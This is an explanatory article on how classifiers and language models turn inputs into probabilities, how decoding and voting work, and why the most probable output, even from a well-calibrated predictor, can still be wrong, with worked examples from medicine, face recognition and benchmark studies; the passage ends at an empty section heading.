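# Probabilistic prediction in AI systems and why the most likely output can still be wrong

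## How does a learned system arrive at its most likely answer?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from data. Its developers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure sets those numbers by working through examples. Classifiers, one common type, sort an input into one of a fixed list of categories, such as a photograph of a mole into "benign" or "malignant". Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text. Both types turn an input into probabilities and usually return an answer that those probabilities favour. An output's model probability is the probability that a trained system assigns to it given the input, which may differ from the chance that the output is true.

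### Training and the log loss

Training relies on maximum likelihood, a principle older than AI, which selects the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces it with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 throws. If each throw has probability p of heads, this result has probability 1140 × p^17 × (1 − p)^3, where 1140 is the number of possible orderings. That probability is about 0.001 for a fair coin (p = 0.5) and reaches its highest value, about 0.243, at p = 0.85, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.85. Hanada points out that no theorem makes this the right choice, and that statisticians use it because many people find it natural.

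Most current learned systems use a neural network, which has millions or billions of parameters where the coin has one, but the aim is the same. Developers usually express this aim through the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. For a photograph of a cat, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The training program takes a small random batch of examples, computes the loss, works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. It then repeats these steps with another batch. If one step raises the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.55, the loss on that photograph falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

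The log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose 100 photographs are so blurred that the model cannot tell them apart, and 70 show cats and 30 show dogs. If the model gives each photograph a 0.7 probability of "cat", the average loss is 0.61. A probability of 0.9 raises it to 0.76, because the loss on the 30 dogs is large, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Aboulalaâ (2026) shows in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the same mathematics governs the training of language models, and adds that no term in this objective refers to the world. A photograph with the wrong label, or a false sentence that many websites repeat, therefore affects the parameters exactly as a true one does.

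### How a classifier picks a category

To a computer, a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The network multiplies these by its parameters, adds up the results, and repeats the process through several layers until it produces one raw score per category. These scores can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

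A classifier might give scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier returns "cat" because it has the highest probability.

This last step discards a good deal of information. The output is "cat" whether the probability of cat was 0.66 or 0.99, unless the software also displays the probability. Softmax also divides all the probability among the listed categories, so a photograph of a toaster still gets probabilities for cat, dog and fox that add up to 1.

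### How a language model builds a text

A language model works the same way but with many more categories, typically tens of thousands. Each category is a token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Nobody has to label the training examples, because the token that actually comes next in any existing text serves as the correct answer.

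The preceding text can greatly change these probabilities. Hanada's example is the phrase "Messi is greater than". Maradona and Ronaldo are the obvious continuations, but after a discussion of the 2022 World Cup final, Mbappé becomes a strong candidate. A system that predicts such words well must have learned something about football.

A "rule" learned by such a system is a regularity in the data that its parameters have come to reflect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with older AI programs, whose rules a programmer wrote out explicitly. Training produces a language model's procedures, which exist only as patterns across billions of numerical weights, with no obvious location. The common phrase "learned rules" can therefore mislead, because no line of code reads "after a country's name, expect its capital".

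Older n-gram models estimated the next word by counting how often it had followed the previous few words. Hanada describes one that uses only the previous two words, so after "London is the biggest city in" it predicts from "city in" alone and may well continue with "India". Using more words does not help much, because long stretches of text almost never repeat. In December 2023 Hanada searched Google for "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary", a sentence true of tens of thousands of people, and found no exact match. A neural network avoids this problem by representing similar contexts with similar lists of numbers, so what it learns from one context also applies to others that never occurred in the training data. This makes the systems useful on new questions, but it also means that a model will produce a fluent continuation even when the answer was not in its training data.

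The probability of a whole text is called its sequence probability. By the product rule, it equals the probability of the first token times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, far too many to list, but the probability of any one of them can be computed by multiplying the 100 token probabilities the model assigns. Even if each of those tokens had probability 0.9, the sequence probability would be only about 0.00003, so a low sequence probability is little indication of a text's quality.

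### Decoding: from probabilities to words

At each step, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding procedure uses these probabilities to choose one. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, but this often does not produce the most probable text.

In a model that writes two-token texts, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three tokens can follow A, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and two can follow B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it produces a text that starts with A and has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It misses the most probable text, which starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the failure to find good texts that start with an improbable token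 as a standard weakness of greedy decoding. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial texts at each step, and keeping two is enough to find the most probable text here.

The main alternative is to draw each token at random. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. The most probable token has the longest piece, but the dart can land elsewhere. When every token is drawn this way, the chance of producing a given text equals its sequence probability, so the 0.36 text in the example would come up in 36% of runs.

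Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of the tokens before the software samples one. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, the larger probabilities grow and the smaller ones shrink, and as T approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding. Above 1, the probabilities become more equal. The table shows this effect for the two-token model.

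| Text | Sequence probability (share of draws at T = 1) | Share of draws at T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.24 | 0.33 | always |
| A, second continuation | 0.18 | 0.18 | never |
| A, third continuation | 0.18 | 0.18 | never |
| B, first continuation | 0.36 | 0.30 | never |
| B, second continuation | 0.04 | less than 0.01 | never |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 made the most probable text, at 0.36, rarer and let the 0.24 text overtake it, because each step sharpens its own probabilities without regard to what comes later. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead, by squaring and rescaling them, would have raised the 0.36 text to 0.51. Zenn and Geiping (2026) state in *When are likely answers right?* that, except in special cases, no temperature setting on single tokens has the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. A low temperature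 therefore makes output more predictable, but it does not reliably produce the model's most probable text.

Plain random drawing can select an absurd token, because every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of such tokens at a few per cent per step. At 3%, a 500-token text is practically certain to include at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Developers therefore exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9 to 0.95, so it allows one or two candidates when the next word is obvious and many when it is not.

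### What a chatbot actually returns

It is mostly wrong to describe a chatbot as a machine that outputs its single most likely answer, as popular accounts often do, though the description fits many classifiers. One reason is the way chatbots decode. According to Aboulalaâ, the norm in conversational systems as of 2026 is random sampling with temperature and top-p, and beam search has disappeared from them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature to 1.0 in the versions they offer to programmers, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses 0.6 in its web interface. Even if the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 picks the leading token ten times in a row only about once in 2,900 attempts.

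Developers have little reason to want the most probable text. In open-ended writing it tends to be short, bland or repetitive, because predictable text carries almost no information. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on mathematical and reasoning tasks. With some newer models, developers no longer have the choice. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that can trigger an error on the October 2026 model Claude Haiku 5.5.

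The probabilities also change after the first round of training. A model trained only to predict web text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of requests and good responses; Hanada mentions one early project with around a million pairs and another that did well with 1,000. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences as a numerical reward, and training then raises the probability of responses with high rewards. For mathematics and code, where software can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly.

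A penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. Under the best trade-off between reward and this penalty, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the second earns one more unit of reward, and β is 1. The second response's probability rises to about 0.64, making it the more likely of the two. After post-training, the most likely response is therefore closer to the one most likely to please the raters, among things people write, and the raters may or may not prefer true responses.

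Written reasoning changes the output again. In February 2025 Hanada gave ChatGPT a puzzle in which five apples cost $15, and someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. Asked for only the price of one orange, ChatGPT replied $5. Asked to explain its reasoning, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $6. This is a single trial on an old model, but the mechanism is general. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text on which the next tokens depend, and once "12 dollars for 2 oranges" is written, "6" is a far more probable continuation than it was straight after the question. Many current models write out such reasoning before they answer, and on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the feature is always on. The overall probability of a final answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it.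 In ordinary use nobody computes that sum, and the user sees the answer from just one line of reasoning.

### Model probability, truth and stated confidence

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, named California as the largest US state by land mass, with a model probability of 59.2%, but the correct answer is Alaska. The 59.2% was a correctly calculated estimate of how text continues after such a question. Aboulalaâ distinguishes the event this number describes, "this token comes next", from the event "this assertion is true". The probabilities of the two events can rise and fall together, and Zenn and Geiping examine when they do, but neither determines the other. A sequence probability also applies to only one exact wording, so "Alaska", "It's Alaska" and "The largest state is Alaska" divide the probability among them even though they make the same claim.

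A chatbot can also state how sure it is, in words or as a percentage, but it generates that statement token by token like any other text. If a user asks "How sure are you?" and the model replies "90%", nothing built into the model forces that figure to match the probability of its earlier answer.

All three quantities can differ on the same question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared them on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question. The main models in the audit answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than that, and 25 to 60 points above the average probability they gave to their answer tokens. For example, a model within those ranges might pick option C with a model probability of 50%, report that it is 90% sure, and be right on only 20% of such questions. These were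 weak models, scoring not far above the 10% expected from blind guessing, so the gaps may differ in size for stronger ones.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 30 models and found that, from one question to the next, stated confidence was on average only weakly associated with the models' internal probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or decline to give one than of whether the answer was right.

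## Can a perfect predictor still be wrong?

Suppose that, unlike in the examples above, each of a system's model probabilities matched the true frequency among cases with the same input. The system would still make mistakes, because an answer with a 70% chance of being true is false 30% of the time. How many mistakes remain depends on the information in the input, and a better algorithm cannot reduce that number.

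### The Bayes classifier and the Bayes error

Suppose a group of patients have records that are identical in everything the system can read, but 70% have disease A and 30% have disease B. Always answering A is wrong for 30% of these patients, and always answering B is wrong for 70%. Matching the true frequencies, by answering A for a random 70% of patients and B for the rest, is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Always answering A is therefore the most accurate policy, even though it misdiagnoses every patient who has B.

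The Bayes classifier is the rule that makes the best such choice for every possible input. Write η(x) for the true probability of disease A given the record x. The Bayes classifier answers A when η(x) is at least 0.5 and B otherwise, so its chance of error on that record is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Averaging over all patients, which the symbol E denotes, gives the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

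Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define the Bayes error as the lowest error rate among all possible classifiers. The formula gives the same number because a classifier must answer A or B for each record, and it can do no better than choose the answer less likely to be wrong. With more than two diseases, the lowest possible error on each record is 1 minus the probability of the most likely disease.

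If half of a clinic's patients have the 70/30 record, and the other half have a record that means B in 95% of cases, the Bayes error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 17.5%. A perfectly calibrated system can still have a higher error rate. In this clinic 37.5% of all patients have A, so a system that ignored the records and gave everyone a 37.5% chance of A would be perfectly calibrated, but it would always answer B and be wrong for 37.5% of patients.

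Nobody knows the true η(x) for real data, but researchers can estimate it by asking many people to label the same item. If 40 of 50 people label a picture "cat", the estimate of η is 0.8. Ushio and colleagues point out a problem with this method. For a two-category version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, an earlier estimate put the Bayes error above the 0.05% error rate that an existing model had achieved, which should be impossible. Their explanation is that the official labels in effect describe the pictures before they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the 50 or so people who labelled each picture for the estimate saw only the shrunken version and so were less certain.

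### Errors that more data can remove

A real system has to learn the 70% from examples. If its training data include only ten patients with the record in question, there is about a 5% chance that most of them had B and a 10% chance of a tie. If the system predicts whichever outcome was more common and breaks ties at random, it will be wrong for 34% of future patients on average. With either 100 or a million examples, the figure is 30.0%. The extra four percentage points with ten examples are reducible error, which more examples remove, and the remaining 30% is irreducible error. Researchers call the corresponding kinds of uncertainty epistemic and aleatoric.

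The 30% error is irreducible only for a system that sees this record and nothing else. Suppose a blood test comes back positive for 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. Among 100 patients, 63 of the 70 with A test positive, along with 3 of the 30 with B. Predictions based on the test result are wrong for 10 patients (the 3 with B who test positive and the 7 with A who test negative), so one new measurement has cut the Bayes error from 30% to 10%. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about measuring additional features, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) applies it to a die, whose roll is random only for a model that does not track the microscopic details of the throw. The same problem arises when a user asks a language model "What is the capital of Georgia?" The user could mean the country or the US state, and one extra word would make clear which.

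Some errors come from the type of model rather than a lack of data. Suppose a disease occurs only in people with exactly one of two symptoms. A model that only adds up points for each symptom will never learn this pattern, however many patients are in its training data, but a more flexible model could learn it from the same records. Researchers disagree about whether to call such error reducible, and *Position* (2025) traces the dispute to conflicting definitions.

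More data can also fail to help because it comes from the wrong place. Young (2026) proves this with a simple example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Someone tosses a coin once and hides the result. In the first town, every label equals the hidden result, while in the second, each label is a fresh coin toss. If all the training data come from the second town, the best prediction for the first is 50%, and a billion more examples from the second town will not change that. A single example from the first town would reveal the hidden result and make the answer certain. Even if one training case in 10,000 came from the first town, a set of 1,000 cases would have a 90% chance of containing none from there.

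Young argues that defending the usual definition of reducible uncertainty by letting "more data" include data of any kind abandons the definition as people use it. Methods that collect extra examples wherever uncertainty looks reducible normally collect more of the same kind. The argument seems right for practical purposes, since a hospital with a million records from its own wards may learn less from another million from the same wards than from a few hundred records taken elsewhere.

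### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

The patient example started with the probability of each disease given the record. Often that probability has to be calculated from the base rate and the reliability of the evidence. For example, a condition might affect 100 people in a population of 100,000, and a detector might catch 99% of them and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
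|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged people have the condition, so a flag is right about 9% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same result from the rates alone:

P(condition given a flag) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The detector gives the correct result for 99% of people, but the healthy group is so large that 1% of it outnumbers all the people with the condition. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people had the condition, the same detector would produce 9,900 true alarms and 900 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be correct.

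Even a flagged person is probably healthy, so the Bayes classifier for this problem classifies everyone as healthy, whatever the detector's result. It makes 100 errors where the detector makes 1,000, but it finds no one who is ill. The harm done by each kind of error therefore matters as well as the number of errors.

A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, about 98 of the 99 true positives and 10 of the 999 false positives will test positive again, so a double positive is right 91% of the time. But if the false positives have a lasting cause, such as a harmless protein that both tests react to, the second test will repeat them and add almost no information.

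### Searching a database of faces

Face recognition involves the same arithmetic on a larger scale, because one search compares a face with every face in a database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from the US standards agency, starts from the false match rate (FMR), the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people. For a database of N faces, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is:

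1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is far below 1

Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching that many records for a person who is not among them would produce about 16 false matches on average, and at least one is practically certain. The police software instead lists the most similar faces for an operator to check, and when the right person is absent, every face on the list is wrong. NIST cautions that this calculation does not fit every product, because some adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate from rising with the size of the database.

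Live cameras search a much shorter list. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records that on 6 January 2026 in Ilford, east London, the police compared an estimated 18,285 passing faces with a watchlist of 16,843 people. If one in a million comparisons had produced a false match, there would have been about 300 false alerts that day. All 12 alerts were correct, so the real rate at the police's chosen threshold must be far lower. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false ones came from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%.

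The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, had a very different result in a trial at London stations. They scanned over 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which relays a report in the newspaper Metro. At the Metropolitan Police's rates, scanning that many faces would produce about one false alert and more than 200 correct ones. Either very few people on the watchlist walked past or the cameras missed them, and the number of alerts is not enough to tell which. Both forces were very unlikely to wrongly flag a passer-by, but 99.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct, while the British Transport Police's only alert was wrong.

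A single false match rate also hides differences between demographic groups, so NIST uses a separate rate for each pair of groups and adds up the results according to who is in the database. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, and ten cases are too few to conclude much from.

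### How errors add up

Multiplying an error rate by the number of decisions gives the expected number of errors. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, were accurate 91% of the time in a February 2026 test by the start-up Oumi. Google handles over five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 50 million wrong answers an hour. This estimate assumes that every search shows an AI Overview and that real searches are as hard as the test questions. Google disputes the second assumption and says the test contains errors.

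This multiplication works even when the errors are related. The chance of finishing a long task without errors is harder to calculate. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to derive the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(p).

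| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Critics of language models use this calculation to argue that long tasks are hopeless. It also shows that a small improvement per step makes much longer tasks achievable. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

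Neither conclusion is safe if the errors are correlated. Take a ten-step task in which each step is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps succeed in 35% of attempts. If every error comes from misreading the instructions, which happens in one attempt out of ten and makes all ten steps wrong, 90% of attempts succeed. Both cases average one wrong step per attempt.

Other kinds of dependence make long tasks harder than p^t suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 more than half its runs contained an error. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the earlier conversation, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The planted totals did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that write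 out their reasoning first.

Even when a model reasons, its accuracy on a step can depend on the rest of the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested a smaller Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, on chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. Accuracy measured on short tasks can therefore overestimate accuracy on the same steps in a longer task.

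Data on realistic tasks are harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, might fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis found that agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than they would at a constant failure rate. He concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

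Zhao shows that the data cannot establish that the risk of error falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even when the risk within each task is constant. Suppose accuracy is 99% at every step in half of all tasks and 90% at every step in the other half. Overall, 63% of ten-step tasks succeed. A constant rate fitted to that figure predicts 10% success at 50 steps, but the true figure is 31%, almost all of it from the easy tasks.

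### Correcting errors along the way

Correction changes the arithmetic most of all. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small OpenAI model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks the right answer with probability:

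p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), where k is the required lead

At 99% accuracy per call, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is effectively zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The model's actual error rate per call was closer to one in a thousand, and the run finished without a mistake.

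The formula assumes independent votes, but the votes in the experiment were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should have both been wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted very long or badly formatted responses, so they discarded those responses and took new votes, though one move still took 18 rounds.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most probable one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) draws on a distinction between errors that vary from one sample to the next, which voting can remove, and gaps in knowledge that produce similar errors every time. Asking a model to review its own work has a similar limit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a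 survey of about 1,500 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. The survey calls the idea that errors compound independently "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

For the patients with identical records, more votes would only make answer A more certain to win. Every vote would use the same record, so the three in ten who have disease B would still get the wrong diagnosis until someone ordered the blood test.

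## Are outputs that a language model finds more probable more often correct?

A sequence probability covers only one exact wording, so the most probable text may not express the most probable answer. Suppose a model can phrase the right answer to a question in three ways, each with a probability of 20%, while one phrasing of a wrong answer has a probability of 25%. Other wrong texts share the remaining 15%. The right answer has a total probability of 60%, but the most probable text is wrong. A program that always returned that text would always get this question wrong, while one that sampled texts according to their probabilities would get it right 60% of the time.

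*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this effect in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers at the time often tested a model on multiple-choice questions by computing the probability of each option and taking the most probable one as the model's answer. One question asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option was "whirlpool bath". Much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which was not an option, so a wrong but more common phrase such as "puddle" can get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" the higher probability when the other option was written "U.S. of A."

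Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". If the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.0001 to 0.01 and that of "puddle" from 0.004 to 0.02, the ratios are 100 and 5, so the correction selects "whirlpool bath", the right option. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of school science questions but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another.

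According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competing wordings cannot change which option wins if all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. With options at 70% and 20%, the gap is 50 points and the unlisted texts have only 10%, so the same option would still win. If a test listed just one of the right phrasings from the first example (20%) against the wrong one (25%), the gap would be 5 points and the unlisted texts would have 55%, so competing wordings could change the result.

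### When the most probable translation was empty

A text's probability also falls as the text gets longer, whether or not it is correct, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.012. If the model also has a 2% chance of stopping before the first word, an empty text is more probable than the translation.

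In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable output of a system that translated English into German. Adding tokens can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one. For 51.8% of the 2,169 test sentences, the most probable output was empty. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, the most probable outputs scored 2.1, while beam search keeping ten partial translations at a time scored 30.3.

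Beam search had missed the most probable output for 58% of the sentences, and the translations stayed usable because of those misses. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that one system's translation quality peaked at a beam width of ten and then fell as wider searches found shorter and shorter outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne also ran a test on about half of their sentences in which the output had to be as long as the human translation. The most probable outputs then scored 37.9, and those from beam search scored 37.0. So probability was a reasonable guide to quality in their system once length was fixed.

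### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

The most thorough evidence comes from Zenn and Geiping, who tested small open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions, here from three subjects), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions about the form of a response).

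They used eight decoding methods. Four work on one token at a time: low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p and a variant that drops every token below a fixed probability. The other four are meant to produce whole texts with high probability: beam search; "best-of-N", which draws up to 32 responses and keeps the most probable; and two versions of power sampling, which approximate drawing from the sharpened probabilities of whole texts.

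| What the researchers compared | Did higher sequence probability go with correctness? |
|---|---|
| Answers to different questions, with the same model and method | Usually, and most strongly in mathematics |
| Different settings of one decoding method | About as often no as yes |
| Different decoding methods | Not reliably |
| Repeated answers to one question | On average no, except in mathematics |

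To compare answers across questions, the researchers sorted a model's answers by probability into ten equal groups and measured the accuracy of each group. On MATH500, accuracy rose with probability in almost a straight line. The rise was weaker on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and it hardly depended on the decoding method.

IFEval was the exception. Among base models, which have had no post-training, more probable responses were less likely to follow the instructions. Post-trained models showed a small positive relationship. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen too few examples of instructions. That seems plausible, since web text rarely continues with a response that obeys an unusual rule.

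Correlations between group averages can make a signal look more useful than it is. If accuracy rose in even steps from 55% in the least probable group of answers to 64% in the most probable group, the correlation could be a perfect 1, yet 36% of the answers in the most probable group would be wrong.

The relationship mostly disappeared among answers to the same question. The researchers drw 32 answers to each question and ranked them by probability. The correlations between probability and correctness were scattered evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. This is probably because a question's difficulty affects both probability and correctness. Easier questions tend to get answers that are more probable and more often correct, which produces a correlation across questions. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so difficulty can't produce a correlation among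 them.

The same reasoning may explain why decoding for higher probability gave little benefit. Even when Zenn and Geiping picked each method's best setting in hindsight, no method reliably beat simple sampling at a temperature of 0.25 on all the benchmarks. Power sampling found more probable texts, but they were not always more accurate. The researchers also trained base models on their own high-probability answers, which often helped on MATH500 and had mixed effects elsewhere. A developer could therefore reasonably use sequence probability to decide which questions to recheck, but it is a poor way to choose between two answers to the same question.

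None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the researchers capped responses at 3,072 tokens. They prompted the models to reason step by step on four of the six benchmarks, but for the main experiments they turned off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, which produces much longer reasoning before the answer. With that mode on, the models often hit the cap before answering, and scores fell on three of the benchmarks. The results may therefore not hold for the much larger reasoning models that most people use in 2026.

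### Voting over repeated answers

Self-consistency draws several responses to a question, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common answer, without using sequence probability. Different wordings no longer compete, because "Alaska" and "It's Alaska" count as votes for the same answer. Different lines of reasoning that reach the same conclusion are also counted together. In the example at the start, the right answer would get about 60 of every 100 votes, and the wrong one about 25. Zenn and Geiping found that, for low-temperature sampling, counting every vote equally worked better than giving more weight to more probable responses, as one would expect if probability is a weak guide to which answer to a given question is right.

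Taking more draws makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most frequent answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, as with the votes on each Towers of Hanoi move. The table shows the chance that a majority vote is right when the draws are independent and there is only one wrong answer.

| Chance that a single answer is right | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
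| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

If a test contained equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would stay at 50% however many votes the software took. Taking more votes would only make the model give the same answers, right and wrong, almost every time.

Self-consistency samples a model's answer to a question many times and picks the most common one. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the errors are spread out. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer will be the most common among 101 samples about 99% of the time. Self-consistency therefore helps when a model makes many different mistakes but still gives the right answer more often than any other, as can happen with slips in arithmetic. If the model makes the same error most of the time, self-consistency makes that error even more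 likely to be the final answer.

A model that nearly always gives the same answer may be consistently right or wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often each happens, using 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and about as accurate. When it wrote out its reasoning, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

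Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every ordering for only 56% of them. Some of the questions also appear to have ambiguous or incorrect answer keys, which inflates the error rates. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but in a small check on newer models, high-agreement answers were also wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

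Agreement among answers still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve of Ding's main comparisons, though the correlation never exceeded 0.6. Stopping once the answers agreed also reduced the number of draws by 60% without changing the error rate.

### Different models, same mistakes

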